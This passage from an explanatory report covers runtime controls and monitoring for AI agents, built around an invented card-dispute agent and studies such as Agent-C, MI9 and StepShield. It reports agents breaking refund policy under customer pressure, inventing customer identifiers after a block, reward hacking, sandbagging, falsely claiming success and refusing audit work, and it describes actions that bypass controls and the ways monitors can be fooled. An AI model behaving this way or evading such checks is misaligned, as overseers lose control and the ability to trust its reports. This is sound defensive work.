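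The refund system must carry out each request exactly as the policy engine approved it and reject any request that did not come through the engine. Otherwise the agent could change the amount after the check or skip the check. The issuer also has to decide what happens when the engine breaks down. It should usually block refunds and letters, since a customer can wait an hour for an $80 refund.

The reason for a refusal should help the model correct its request without revealing too much. Attackers can learn protected facts just from which requests a system refuses, according to research that Toyoda and colleagues cite.

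### Why the check must sit outside the model

An agent could break the issuer's rules if they were only written into its prompt. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave a shop's customer-service agent a written policy that refunds must go to the original payment method or a gift card. A simulated customer who had paid by credit card insisted on a refund to a PayPal account and threatened to complain. The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading model at the time, tried to send the money to PayPal.

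Newer models may follow such instructions more reliably, but a firm cannot count on it. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (Kahani, Barati and Addae, 2026) points out that refusals differ between models and versions, that attackers can persuade a model not to refuse, and that one update can remove a refusal the firm was unknowingly relying on. The paper therefore tests its control on an agent set up to do whatever the user asks. A firm would be wise to do the same, because a test with a well-behaved model cannot show whether the control or the model itself prevented a violation.

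The facts behind the decision also have to come from outside the model. One simulated customer in their tests claimed to have agreed to marketing emails the day before. Their system ignores such claims and counts consent only if the firm's own consent process recorded it. For the dispute agent, proof of identity should likewise come from the issuer's login system, never from the customer's message.

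### Permissions

The simplest inline check tests whether the agent is allowed to use a given tool on given data. The design by Fatouros and colleagues attaches an identity record to every task. For each tool call, the system checks that the tool is on the record's list of permitted tools and that the call's contents have the expected format. A firm can put its procedures and terminology in the prompt, but the prompt cannot grant permissions.

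Under least privilege, the dispute agent would receive a credential that gives access to only one customer's account and expires when the case closes. If a dishonest merchant hid an instruction to look up another customer, the lookup would fail even if the model attempted it. The issuer could also withdraw the refund tool as soon as the agent had paid or declined the claim. A system called Progent narrows permissions during a task in this way. Toyoda and colleagues report that it withstood the only published test in which attackers adapted to such a control, but that test used a single attack template.

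Permissions do not distinguish good uses of a tool from bad ones. Fatouros and colleagues acknowledge that their record does not stop an attack hidden in a document the agent is allowed to read, or a valid tool call based on false information. They would add filters and human review to handle both cases.

### Rules on single actions

A rule can be more selective than a permission because it can depend on the details of a request. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for such rules, each with a trigger, a condition and a response. In the paper's example, the trigger is a money transfer, the condition is that the recipient is not a verified family member, and the response is to ask the user. The system can also stop the task, carry out a preset action, or tell the model which rule it broke and have it plan again. Replanning is the weakest of these responses because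 it depends on the model that proposed the bad action.

Researchers tested the rules on three kinds of agent. An agent that writes and runs code received 750 risky instructions, such as copying sensitive files, and tried to run 422 programs. The rules flagged 333 of them (79%), or 91% after excluding two categories in which the agent's code turned out not to contain the flaw. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and judged about one in six harmless.

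A simulated household robot received hazardous instructions, such as pouring water onto a laptop. Adding rules cut the share of hazardous tasks it completed from as much as 79% in some categories to zero. A single rule, which allowed pouring only onto listed objects such as houseplants, covered 96 hazardous cases. The rules also reduced the robot's success rate on safe tasks from 58.6% to 54.3%. With rules, a driving system obeyed the law in all eight scenarios where it had previously broken it.

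Evaluating the rules took one to three milliseconds, while the code and robot tasks lasted 10 to 25 seconds on average. The delay is much longer when a rule requires human involvement. The results are somewhat better than a firm should expect, because the researchers wrote the rules from the test sets' own descriptions of the risks, while a firm has to identify the risks itself.

Language models can help write the rules, with mixed results. Given a tenth of the code cases, OpenAI's o1, an older model, wrote rules that caught 87% of the risky code in the rest. Some of the rules were too narrow and protected only the system files named in the examples. For the robot, a vague instruction about unsafe pouring led to a rule that banned all pouring, including watering houseplants. An issuer that drafts rules this way should therefore test them on ordinary disputes as well as fraudulent ones.

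### Rules on the order of actions

The same refund request can be acceptable after an identity check but not before. Kamath and colleagues built a system called Agent-C for rules that depend on what the agent has already done. One of its rules for an online shop lets the agent open an order only after it has looked up the customer by email and found someone, and only if that person owns the order.

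Agent-C translates the rules and the trace so far into formal logic, adds the proposed call, and passes them to a solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. If no possible continuation of the task could satisfy the rules, Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another. It can regenerate part of a request when the model's internal probabilities are available, but it has to prompt commercial models such as Claude again.

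Rules that require a later action are harder to enforce. If the issuer requires a letter after every refusal, no check before the refusal can guarantee that the agent will send it. When the agent tries to finish, Agent-C can detect that the letter is missing and end the task with an error, but somebody then has to write to the customer.

The researchers tested Agent-C on 115 retail and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, a standard set of simulated customer-service problems. They added 34 attacks in which a customer wanted something forbidden, such as the details of another person's order. They compared Agent-C with AgentSpec and with DynaGuard, which uses a second language model to judge each action against a written policy. The table gives the retail results.

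| Model and control | Ordinary tasks with no rule broken | Ordinary tasks completed with no rule broken | Attacks that caused harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, no control | 38% | 26% | 14% |
| Qwen3-32B, DynaGuard | 77% | 10% | 20% |
| Qwen3-32B, AgentSpec | 84% | 37% | 2% |
| Qwen3-32B, Agent-C | 100% | 53% | 0% |
| GPT-5, no control | 92% | 71% | 4% |
| GPT-5, Agent-C | 100% | 74% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no control | 93% | 77% | 29% |
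| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Agent-C | 100% | 80% | 0% |

The perfect scores are less remarkable than they look, because Agent-C enforces the benchmark's own policies and should never break them if the software works. There were also only 17 retail attacks, so 29% is just five of them. The increase in completed tasks under Agent-C is more interesting, and probably happened because the model got another chance after a bad request. But with Qwen3-32B on the airline tasks, AgentSpec did slightly better, at 39% against 36%. Claude with Agent-C followed every rule but completed only 44% of the airline tasks.

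Agent-C also slowed the work. With Qwen3-32B, an ordinary task took 480 seconds on average, compared with 409 under AgentSpec, 494 under DynaGuard and 333 with no control. Some of the extra time may be spent on necessary steps, since an agent that skips the identity check finishes sooner. A delay of this size would matter little to a customer waiting for a decision on a disputed charge, but it would be far too long for a trading system.

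Kahani and colleagues apply the same idea to European data protection law. Their system checks that the firm has consent where it relies on consent, uses data only for purposes it has declared, processes only the data it needs, and discloses nothing about a person after a valid request for erasure. The system labels every event in the trace with the kinds of personal data it contains and the purpose it serves. It then checks the event against these duties and forwards it, removes the unnecessary data, or blocks it.

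Four agents, including one that collected identity documents from new bank customers, each faced 400 attack conversations. Without a control, the bank's agent misused data for marketing in all 100 attacks that tried to bypass consent. With perfect labels, the system stopped every violation by all four agents, raised no false alarms on ordinary requests, and typically added about two millionths of a second per event.

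Real labels are never perfect, so the researchers also tested the effect of labelling errors. When the labelling missed 10% of data categories, up to 12% of violations got through, depending on the agent and the type of attack. When it missed half, up to 60% did. Adding false labels at a rate of 10% raised the false alarm rate to as much as 16%. Recognising personal data in ordinary language is evidently harder than getting the logic right.

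The bank example also shows why the purpose of an action matters. A simple filter that blocked any tool call containing sensitive fields, such as identity numbers, stopped 98% of ordinary onboarding requests, even though banks are legally required to collect that information.

### The dispute agent's rules

The card issuer could begin with three rules. In the table, the agent proposes a refund of *x* dollars in case *c* at time *t*.

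| Rule (invented example) | In simple logic | If the refund fails the check |
|---|---|---|
| No refund without an earlier identity check in the same case | For some time *s* < *t*, identity_confirmed(*c*) is true at *s* | Refuse it |
| At most $500 a case | paid(*c*) + *x* ≤ 500 | Hold it for approval |
| At most $6,000 an hour in total | paid_this_hour + *x* ≤ 6,000 | Stop all refunds and alert the owner |

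The customer logs in to file her dispute, and the login system records her identity under the case number, so the first rule adds no work for the agent. The second rule adds up all the refunds in a case, so the agent can no longer avoid approval by splitting a $900 claim into two $450 refunds. A customer could still get around this rule by filing one claim as two cases, so the issuer may also want a monthly limit for each customer.

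The third rule is a spending cap. Normal refunds total $4,000 an hour. If a fault begins adding $2,400 an hour in wrong refunds at the start of an hour, the total rises at $6,400 an hour and reaches the cap after about 56 minutes, when the agent has wrongly paid about $2,250. With only a daily review, the loss could grow to $48,000 over the 20 hours the agent runs each day.

How long the fault runs depends on how the issuer counts the hour. If the total resets on the hour and the fault starts just over ten minutes past, the total stays slightly below $6,000 until the reset, so the fault can run for about 106 minutes and cost $4,250. If the cap always covers the previous 60 minutes, it stops the fault after 50 minutes, whenever the fault starts. The stop also has to last until a person has looked into the fault. A cap that paused refunds only until the next hour would allow another $2,250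 of wrong refunds every hour.

The agent's record already includes a limit of 60 refunds an hour, which would detect this fault sooner, after about 45 minutes. But that limit would allow 60 refunds of $500, a total of $30,000, while the spending cap would stop them after 12. Both limits are easy to run, so it makes sense to have both, though neither would ever detect a fault that costs $80 an hour.

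If the issuer runs several copies of the agent, two refunds can pass the check at the same moment because neither is in the total yet. The refund system should therefore reserve the money before it approves a request. Agent-C's guarantee has a similar weakness, since Kamath and colleagues assume that no other program changes the data during the check.

### What rules cannot do

An $80 refund to a customer who did receive her goods satisfies all three rules. The agent could also read delivery evidence for somebody else's parcel and quote that person's address in a letter without breaking any of them, because it is allowed to read the evidence and write the letter. The issuer could add a rule against addresses in letters, but only if somebody anticipated the problem.

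Many legal duties, such as an American issuer's duty to investigate claims reasonably, cannot be written as formal rules. A program can verify that the agent opened the delivery evidence before deciding, but not that its conclusion was reasonable. Fairness is even harder to check. If the agent declines more claims from one ethnic group than from another, the pattern appears only across thousands of cases, and the issuer may not have the data needed to see it.

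Even duties that look precise can be read in more than one way. Kahani and colleagues describe their formulas as one reasonable interpretation of the law. They gave a language model the legal text and asked it to judge a sample of the violations their test had found. The model agreed with the test on 88% of the sample, but on only 71% of the violations involving consent.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, describes translating requirements into formal language as the main bottleneck. On one benchmark of planning problems, 96% of GPT-4o's translations were grammatically valid but only 25% had the right meaning. The best specially trained model reached 34%. Mistranslated rules are dangerous because a check based on one can report no violation when there is one. Translation may work better for company policies. When Kamath and colleagues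 had Claude Sonnet 4.5 turn the shop's written policy into rules, an agent did exactly as well under those rules as under the handwritten ones.

The survey finds that runtime checks are the most mature way to enforce safety, but that their guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences. Its most worrying evidence is a study of two smaller models on τ-bench, in which the controls blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions but the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings. The survey calls this gap the "verifier tax". When an identity check stopped the agents, they made up customer identifiers and tried again. The survey rates the certainty of this evidence as very low because nobody has replicated the figures.

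On the same benchmark, however, agents completed more tasks with Agent-C than without it. The studies used different models, but according to the survey, Agent-C also steers the model towards a permitted action, whereas other controls only block. That seems a plausible explanation, because an agent that is only blocked still has the same goal and one fewer way to reach it.

Repeated attempts make it more likely that a bad request will get past the check. If each bad request had an independent 6% chance of getting through, an agent that tried ten times would have a 46% chance of succeeding at least once. A limit of three attempts would reduce that to 17%, so the issuer could pass a case to a person after the third refusal. It should also compare every customer identifier with its own records. Of seven systems that Dantas and colleagues compare, six do not address false credentials and the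 seventh does so only partly.

Strict rules also block legitimate requests. A widow who disputes a charge on her late husband's card cannot verify her identity as the cardholder, so the first rule blocks her refund. That may be the right default, but the legal deadline for her claim still applies, and an employee has to take over the case. The issuer needs to count the legitimate customers it turns away as well as the wrong refunds it makes, because the strictest rules would always look best if it measured only wrong refunds.

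### Actions that never reach the check

All of this assumes that the agent's actions pass through the policy engine. The guardscope framework, which Toyoda and colleagues used to compare what controls record, also measures which actions those controls check. The researchers ran two programs for operating agents, Pi and OpenClaw. The controls were two gateways (Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit and agentgateway), Pi's own permission system and policy engine, and the operating-system control ActPlane.

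Before each run, guardscope sends an action that the policy must refuse, and it starts the run only if the control refuses the action and logs the refusal. It then replays its 15 actions and sorts them into three groups: those a control checked, those that bypassed the control, and those stopped by something outside the policy, such as a network block. When a control reports a refusal, guardscope uses its independent sensor to confirm that the action had no effect.

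The controls had the same gaps in checking actions as in recording them. A gateway combined with controls in the agent's program reached only tool calls, and ActPlane reached only other kinds of action. Of the 15 possible routes, five bypass every control outside the operating system, including background programs that keep running after a tool call ends. Adding more controls of the same kind does not close those gaps. ActPlane stopped one action outright, but it missed a type of network message it does not yet cover and failed to load on two other versions of the operating system's core. Gateways have the narrowest coverage, yet they are the largest group among the products the researchers classified.

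These findings are about whether a control checks an action, but a control can still wrongly allow an action it has checked. The researchers did not test the controls against attackers.

Blocking the network was a simple fix for some of the gaps. It stopped both direct connections in the test, with no need to judge either one. The card issuer can do the same. If the dispute agent cannot run code and can connect only to the model and the policy engine, few other routes remain. The issuer can also copy guardscope's opening step. Every morning, before the agent starts work, a program could request a refund on a test account with no identity check and confirm that no money moves.

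## Detecting harmful behaviour that fixed rules miss

No limit on amounts or on the order of steps will stop the dispute agent from paying $80 to a customer who did receive her parcel. To find the mistake, the issuer has to examine the case itself or notice an odd pattern across many cases. A monitor is software that does this and raises an alert. Because it infers harm from evidence, it will miss some harmful cases and flag some harmless ones, and the issuer has to know how often each error occurs before relying on it.

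### Kinds of detector

| Detector | What it needs | What it could catch (invented examples) | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical alarm | Counts, amounts and their normal range | A jump in refusals | A single bad letter |
| Path comparison | A description of the expected steps | A refusal with no look at the delivery evidence | The right steps with the wrong conclusion |
| Drift measure | Traces from a period the issuer trusts | A gradual rise in refusals | A fault already present in that period |
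| AI monitor | The trace, the policy and a second model | A letter that quotes a stranger's address | Mistakes that the second model also makes |
| Predictive monitor | Many past traces, including some that ended badly | A case that is likely to end in a bad letter | Kinds of harm that have never occurred |

Statistical alarms are the cheapest way to detect harmful behaviour that fixed rules miss. The card issuer already stops the agent at 60 refunds an hour, but nothing limits refusals. The agent normally refuses about 50 claims an hour, and an alarm set at 65 would go off by chance about once a month, which is tolerable. Finer counts, such as refusals per merchant, can find smaller problems but produce more false alarms. The agent would refuse all ten disputes against one merchant by chance about once in 1,000 times, so if it does, the merchant may have hidden an instruction in its evidence.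 But an issuer that checks 1,000 merchants with ten disputes each should expect about one honest merchant to show the same pattern.

A path comparison compares the agent's calls with the steps of a normal case. An inline check can block a call that breaks a rule about the order of steps. Other departures are only unusual, such as reading the policy three times or reopening the account after a refund. These may justify reviewing the case, but not blocking the agent.

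An AI monitor is a language model that receives the trace, the firm's policy and instructions to look for particular kinds of harm. It returns a verdict or a score, and the firm chooses the score that triggers an alert. It is the only detector in the table that can recognise a bad argument for refusing a claim.

Predictive monitors estimate the chance of a future violation. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) describes one called Pro2Guard, which represents an agent as a Markov chain. In a Markov chain, the probability of moving to each state depends only on the current state. Suppose a merchant's evidence covers several parcels and, based on past traces, the agent then has a 6.6% chance of sending a letter with a stranger's address. If the agent reopens the evidence, as it does 60% of the time, the chance falls to 1%. If it goes straight to a refusal, the chance rises to 15%, and the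 issuer could hold the letter.

These percentages are invented, and real ones would be hard to estimate because the issuer would need hundreds of traces with several parcels to tell 1% from 3%. Ferrando suggests that language models could help by predicting how a trace is likely to continue, but warns that they may be too slow for systems with strict time limits. The paper sets out a research agenda and does not report any tests.

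### MI9, a system designed for banks

*MI9* (2025) combines several of these detectors. Wang, Singhal and colleagues wrote the paper in the model risk management department of Barclays, a British bank, though the views are their own.

MI9 first converts the records of different agent programs into standard events. These cover the agent's planning, such as setting a goal or reading from memory; its actions, such as tool calls; and its exchanges with people and other agents. The system then passes each event to the detectors that use it. If a vendor's software reveals only the agent's actions, the detectors get less information.

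A score called the Agency-Risk Index determines how much monitoring an agent receives. It averages 12 ratings of the agent's autonomy, adaptability and ability to carry information from one session to the next. The dispute agent would probably score low on the last two, because it follows a fixed procedure and starts afresh with every case. Unlike the OCC's factors, the index does not count the $80,000 that the agent pays out each day.

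MI9 compares paths using finite-state machines, which are programs that track how far a sequence of events has progressed. In the paper's example, a bank transfer puts the machine into a waiting state. If a manager's approval does not arrive within 60 seconds, the machine reports a violation. The paper states that records arriving out of order may hide a violation but never cause a false alarm. That seems doubtful here, since an approval whose record arrived too late would look missing.

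The drift detector is the most useful part for catching problems that no rule describes. It keeps a separate baseline for each of the agent's goals, so a change of task does not look like a change of behaviour. The dispute agent could have one baseline for charges that customers do not recognise and another for goods that never arrived. A postal strike would then increase missing-goods claims without triggering an alarm about how the agent handles them.

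To compare the current mix of events with the baseline, MI9 uses a measure called Jensen-Shannon divergence. If *p* is an event's share in the baseline, *q* its share now and *m* the average of the two, then:

Divergence = ½ Σ *p* log₂(*p*/*m*) + ½ Σ *q* log₂(*q*/*m*)

The result is 0 for identical patterns and 1 for patterns with nothing in common. If the dispute agent's refusals rise from 50% to 60% of its 2,000 daily cases, it refuses 200 more customers a day, but the divergence is only about 0.007. Chance alone would typically produce about 0.0001 at that volume, so the issuer should compare the result with that figure, not with 1. For quantities such as response times, MI9 uses the Mann-Whitney test, which ranks old and new values together and checks whether the new ones tend to be higher or lower.

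MI9 treats drift as a reason for closer attention, not as a violation. If a trading agent keeps taking positions of unusual size while its goal stays the same, the system might limit position sizes until a person reviews the case. This is sensible because an agent's behaviour can also change for good reasons.

The evaluation used 1,033 invented scenarios and no live agents. Google's Gemini models wrote the scenarios, generated the logs and judged the results.

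| Result in the MI9 evaluation | MI9 | OpenTelemetry with policy rules | LangSmith with policy rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations detected | 99.8% | 94.0% | 68.5% |
| Violations with an earlier warning sign | 67% | 34% | 11% |
| Attempted violations blocked | 58% | 12% | 2% |

OpenTelemetry and LangSmith are common tools for recording what software does. Neither received the planning events that MI9 collects, so the comparison with MI9 mainly shows that a system detects more violations when it has more information. MI9 also blocked far fewer violations than it detected.

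The paper reports a false positive rate of about 0.01%, but it divides false alarms by the number of detections. The usual calculation divides them by the number of harmless cases, and the researchers built their traces around violations. The figure therefore does not show how many alerts MI9 would raise in an ordinary day of 2,000 mostly harmless disputes. Wang and colleagues accept that MI9 still needs live trials and tests against people who attack the monitoring itself. A bank could usefully borrow from MI9's design, but the reported detection rate does not predict how much harmful behaviour the system would catch at that bank.

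### How well AI monitors perform

Better measurements of AI monitors come from software engineering. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors on traces of coding agents, half of which contained harm such as stealing data or deleting a database. Language models generated the traces from a catalogue of 127 incident patterns, and security specialists marked the step at which each harmful trace went wrong. The monitors saw one proposed step at a time, before the agent carried it out. The main test used 108 harmful and 108 harmless traces, from incident patterns that the researchers had not used to develop the monitors.

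| Detector in the StepShield test | Harmful traces caught | Harmless traces flagged | Catches that came within three steps of the first harmful one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 847 text patterns | 86% | 78% | 23% |
| 23 kinds of behavioural constraint | 24% | 25% | 8% |
| AI monitor (GPT-4.1-mini) | 95% | 5.6% | 89% |
| Text patterns first, AI monitor for unclear steps | 76% | 44% | 40% |

The text patterns caught a respectable number of harmful traces, but their alerts came five steps too early on average, while the agent was still doing legitimate work. Alerts at random steps would have been about as well timed. The AI monitor usually flagged the harmful step itself. Its timing was worst for subtle permission changes and hidden data transfers, where some of its alerts came before the agent had done anything wrong.

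The combined detector did worse than the AI monitor alone because the text patterns could flag a step as harmful without any further check. In *Agent-Sentry* (2026), the first layer can allow or block an action, the second can only allow it, and a language model judges whatever remains. A firm that uses a cheap first layer to save money should use it mostly to clear harmless actions.

Newer models show a similar trade-off between catching more misbehaviour and raising fewer false alarms. In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) had five models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Opus 4.8, read the logs of agents working on test tasks. People had already checked these logs for misbehaviour. With the alert threshold set to flag 5% of harmless logs, the best models caught nearly all reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to get a good score, and about 80% of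 sandbagging, in which an agent deliberately performs below its ability. Hall and Thompson conclude that such auditors are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but unsuitable where a firm must catch nearly every case. Two other models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to audit the logs, so a firm has to test a model before relying on it as a monitor.

AI monitors are much worse at detecting false claims that work is complete. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), agents often reported success when the records showed they had failed. The study scored monitors by their chance of ranking a randomly chosen bad case above a randomly chosen good one, where guessing gives 0.5. On simulated customer service, none of the five AI judges exceeded 0.65 with any set of instructions. Simple classifiers trained on the words in the traces reached 0.83, even on tasks absent from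 their training data, and ran 3,300 times faster. For the same amount of human review, they found four to eight times as many false successes as the best AI judge.

This result matters more to a card issuer than the coding test results because it concerns agents that serve customers. The dispute agent might report a refund as posted when the refund system had rejected it. The issuer should check the claim against the ledger before paying for another model to assess it.

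Agreement between an AI monitor and another check can also be misleading. *AgentLTL* (2026) compared a language model with a program that tested whether agents' answers had support in their traces. They agreed on 77.6% of 1,917 traces, but the model accepted only 6.4% of the answers and the program 20.9%, and two checkers with those rates would agree about 75% of the time by chance. One therefore cannot replace the other, though the comparison does not show which was right.

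### OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents

The largest published example of live monitoring is OpenAI's monitoring of the coding agents its own staff use. In March 2026 the company described a monitor built on its GPT-5.4 model. The system had reviewed tens of millions of agent runs and could flag a problem within 30 minutes, according to AINews. *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* (Ellis, 2026) reports that in five months it sent people about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none of the highest severity. Many of the 1,000 came from deliberate tests.

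That is fewer than one alert in 10,000 runs, so a monitor can cover a huge volume of work without overwhelming the people who review its alerts. It is harder to tell how much the monitor missed. It found every incident that staff had reported independently, but staff report only what they notice. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure the share of cases missed in real traffic. A bank would have the same difficulty, since nobody knows how many harmful cases its live traffic contains.

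OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists the layers the company had in place by October: activation probes, a model that reviews the agent's work, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, followed by a human response. Activation probes are small detectors that read a model's internal activity instead of its text. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that these probes can detect reward hacking efficiently and in real time. A card issuer that rents its model usually cannot see the model's internal activity, so it would have to ask the vendor to run the probes.

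OpenAI tests its monitoring system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits current traffic. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that outside testers have found gaps in the system.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports that the new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used by the work it covers. For the dispute agent, the overhead would depend on how often its monitor read the trace. If each call adds 5 kilobytes to the trace, the agent's model processes 390 kilobytes of input in a case. A monitor that read the 60-kilobyte trace once at the end would process about 15% as much. Reading the trace so far before the refund decision and again before the letter would raise this to about 26%, and reading it at every call would double the total input. A smaller monitoring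 model would cost less. In the StepShield test, Claude Opus 4 cost 50 times as much as GPT-4.1-mini and caught slightly fewer harmful traces.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose 2 of the dispute agent's 2,000 daily cases are harmful, and the issuer has a monitor that catches 90% of harmful cases and flags 1% of harmless ones. On an average day, the monitor raises 1.8 true alerts (90% of 2) and about 20 false ones (1% of 1,998), so about 8% of its alerts are true.

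The monitor is not badly built. Harmless cases outnumber harmful ones by almost a thousand to one, so even a small error rate among them produces more alerts than the harmful cases can. In general:

Share of alerts that are real = (harmful cases × share caught) ÷ (harmful cases × share caught + harmless cases × false alarm rate)

| Monitor applied to the dispute agent | True alerts a day | False alarms a day | Alerts that are real |
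|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, flags 1% of harmless cases | 1.8 | 20 | 8% |
| Catches 90%, flags 0.1% of harmless cases | 1.8 | 2 | 47% |
| StepShield's AI monitor: 95.4% and 5.6% | 1.9 | 112 | 1.7% |
| StepShield's test of o4-mini: 88% and 0.9% | 1.8 | 18 | 9% |

The last two rows assume that results from coding agents would carry over to card disputes, which nobody has shown. They do show how much the choice of monitor depends on how rare the harm is. Felicia and colleagues preferred GPT-4.1-mini to o4-mini, another OpenAI model, because it caught more harmful traces for the money. They calculated that 60% of its alerts would be real if 8.1% of traces were harmful. At the dispute agent's rate of 0.1%, o4-mini would be the better choice because it would give up few true alerts and avoid over 90 false alarms a day. However, its 0.9% false-alarm rate probably comes from a single false alarm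 among 108 harmless traces, so the issuer would have to measure the rate on far more of its own cases.

Alerting on single tool calls makes the problem worse. The agent makes 24,000 calls a day, so a false alarm rate of 1% per call would produce about 240 false alarms a day. A vendor that advertises "99% accuracy" should therefore have to specify whether the figure applies to calls or to cases. Accuracy is a poor measure either way, because a monitor that never raised an alert would be correct in 99.9% of the dispute agent's cases.

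An alert with an 8% chance of being real is still useful. On average, 22 flagged cases include 1.8 harmful ones, compared with about 0.02 in 22 cases chosen at random. The issuer could also send the 22 to a second, more careful monitor. If it also caught 90% of harmful cases and flagged 1% of harmless ones, it would pass on 1.6 true alerts and 0.2 false ones a day, so almost nine in ten alerts would be real. This works only if the two monitors make different mistakes. If the second flags the same harmless cases as the first, the issuer pays for another check that doesn't remove the false alerts.

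### Testing a monitor with planted cases

The false alarm rate is easier to measure than the miss rate. Nearly all of the dispute agent's real cases are harmless, so the issuer can run the monitor on them for a few days and have people check what it flags. Harmful cases that the monitor misses raise no alert, so the issuer has to create harmful cases and test how many the monitor catches.

A tester could copy old disputes into a test system and plant one fault in each. In one case the delivery evidence might belong to another customer, in another the merchant's file might contain a hidden instruction, and in a third the letter might give a reason that the agent never considered. The tester would then mix these cases with ordinary ones and count how many the monitor flags.

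The calculation is the same as for clean cases in a staged release. If the monitor catches all 60 cases, the issuer can say with 95% confidence that the monitor misses fewer than 5% of such cases. If it misses one of the 60, that limit rises to about 7.7%, and the issuer would need 93 cases with only one miss to support the 5% limit.

The result applies only to cases like those planted. If the 60 cases include ten each of six kinds of fault, catching all ten of one kind supports only the claim that the miss rate for that kind is below about 26%. The issuer should plant more of the faults that could do the most damage.

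Easy test cases also make a monitor look good. In *Parsing the Stream* (2026), rule-based detectors found all 48 faults planted in 30 synthetic traces and raised no false alarms on clean ones. By the same arithmetic, this supports a miss rate below about 6%, but only for faults whose form the researchers had defined in advance. The paper also cites a benchmark on which the best language model scored only about 11% at finding errors in traces. The contrast suggests that rule-based detectors do well at faults that can be described exactly, and that realistic faults are much harder to find.

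Someone other than the monitor's builder should write the planted cases and replace them regularly, because otherwise the builder will tend to tune the monitor to the test. The issuer should repeat the test whenever the monitor's model, instructions or threshold changes. It should also plant kinds of faults not mentioned in the monitor's instructions, since the next real fault may be one of those.

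### How monitors fail

An AI monitor may share the agent's blind spots. According to the public website for *Scalable Runtime Governance for Agentic AI in Financial Services*, AI checkers judge whether an output seems reasonable, so fluent mistakes pass. The evaluator METR encountered this problem in 2026 when it used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse about 1,300 transcripts left by the OpenAI agents that had hacked Hugging Face. Hall and Thompson report that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

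Suppose the dispute agent refuses a customer's claim, and its trace contains "Delivered, signed for by the customer" and somebody else's signature. A monitor that reads only the agent's summary will probably accept the refusal. A monitor from a different vendor may help, but different models learn from much of the same text and may make the same mistakes. It is safer to give the monitor facts from outside the trace, such as the name on the courier's own record. The monitor also reads whatever the merchant wrote, so a hidden instruction could target the monitor as well as the agent.

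Monitoring can also fail for a less technical reason. Staff complain about the 20 false alarms a day, so the operations team raises the threshold, and alerts fall from 22 a day to six. If the monitor now catches 50% of harmful cases instead of 90%, the number it misses rises from 73 a year to 365. Nobody notices, because the chart of daily alerts shows only the drop in alerts, which looks like an improvement. The issuer can guard against this by rerunning the planted cases before the threshold is changed, and by having someone who does not handle the alerts approve the change.

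Changing the agent can create the same false comfort. OpenAI's account includes a section on monitoring agents without giving them an incentive to evade detection, a risk that arises when a developer trains an agent against its monitor. A card issuer rarely trains models, but its engineers might keep rewriting the agent's prompt until the alerts stop. That may happen because the problem is fixed or because the agent's mistakes now look acceptable to the monitor.

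A monitor can miss slow drift if its baseline shifts along with the agent's behaviour. Some systems, including MI9, adjust their thresholds to recent variation so that ordinary change does not set off alarms. Suppose the issuer compares each week's refusals with the week before, and the share refused rises by half a percentage point a week. Chance alone produces differences of about that size, so no alarm goes off. After 40 weeks the agent refuses 70% of claims, up from 50%. If the issuer also kept a fixed baseline from when it last validated the agent, the change would stand out after about a month. A fixed baseline goes out of date as customers and merchants change, which is a reason to use both comparisons.

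A low overall error rate can hide serious problems in a small group of cases. Suppose that 20 of the 2,000 daily disputes come from families of cardholders who have died, and the agent wrongly refuses half of them. This raises the overall error rate by only half a percentage point. The issuer can find such problems by measuring results separately for groups of cases that differ in important ways. This takes judgement, because the number of possible groups is enormous and some will look bad by chance.

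Customers' reactions can reveal failures that no one thought to look for. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses reasoning models to find unknown kinds of misbehaviour from users' responses. For the dispute agent, useful signs would include reopened disputes, complaints to a regulator and replies such as "this is not my address". These signs arrive days after the harm, but they do not require a model to have recognised it. They will still miss customers who give up without complaining.

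### Blocking or alerting afterwards

A monitor can act as an inline check, holding an action until it returns a result, or it can let the action go ahead and raise an alert afterwards. Felicia and colleagues assumed an inline check, so a firm that reads traces after the fact cannot expect to prevent as much harm as their results suggest. An alert three steps late would reach the dispute agent's owner nine seconds after a wrong refund, and the agent would already have sent the customer the letter.

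Blocking slows the agent down. The dispute agent takes 36 seconds per case and makes a call every three seconds. If a monitor takes two seconds to check a call and holds every call, a case takes 60 seconds and the agent's capacity falls from 100 cases an hour to 60. If the monitor holds only the refund decision and the letter, a case takes 40 seconds and the agent can handle 90 an hour. The customer would not notice four extra seconds, and the issuer could make up the lost capacity by running a second copy of the agent.

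Mistaken blocks cause more trouble than the delay. A monitor that flags 1% of harmless cases would hold up about 20 legitimate customers a day until somebody reviewed their files. If it raised alerts afterwards instead, those customers would get their decisions on time, and staff could dismiss the false alarms without anyone outside the firm knowing. But an alert that took 30 minutes, as OpenAI's could in March, would arrive after the dispute agent had handled another 50 cases.

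The better arrangement therefore depends on what the issuer can undo. It makes sense to hold letters and to let $80 refunds go through with an alert afterwards. Refusals fall in between, because the issuer can reverse one only if someone finds the mistake before the customer gives up.

The issuer could also use two thresholds on the same score. The monitor would hold the few letters that look very suspicious and raise an alert about other suspicious letters after they had gone out. Before letting a new monitor block letters, the issuer could run it silently for a few weeks and count how many legitimate customers it would have delayed.

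## Having people approve, watch and intervene

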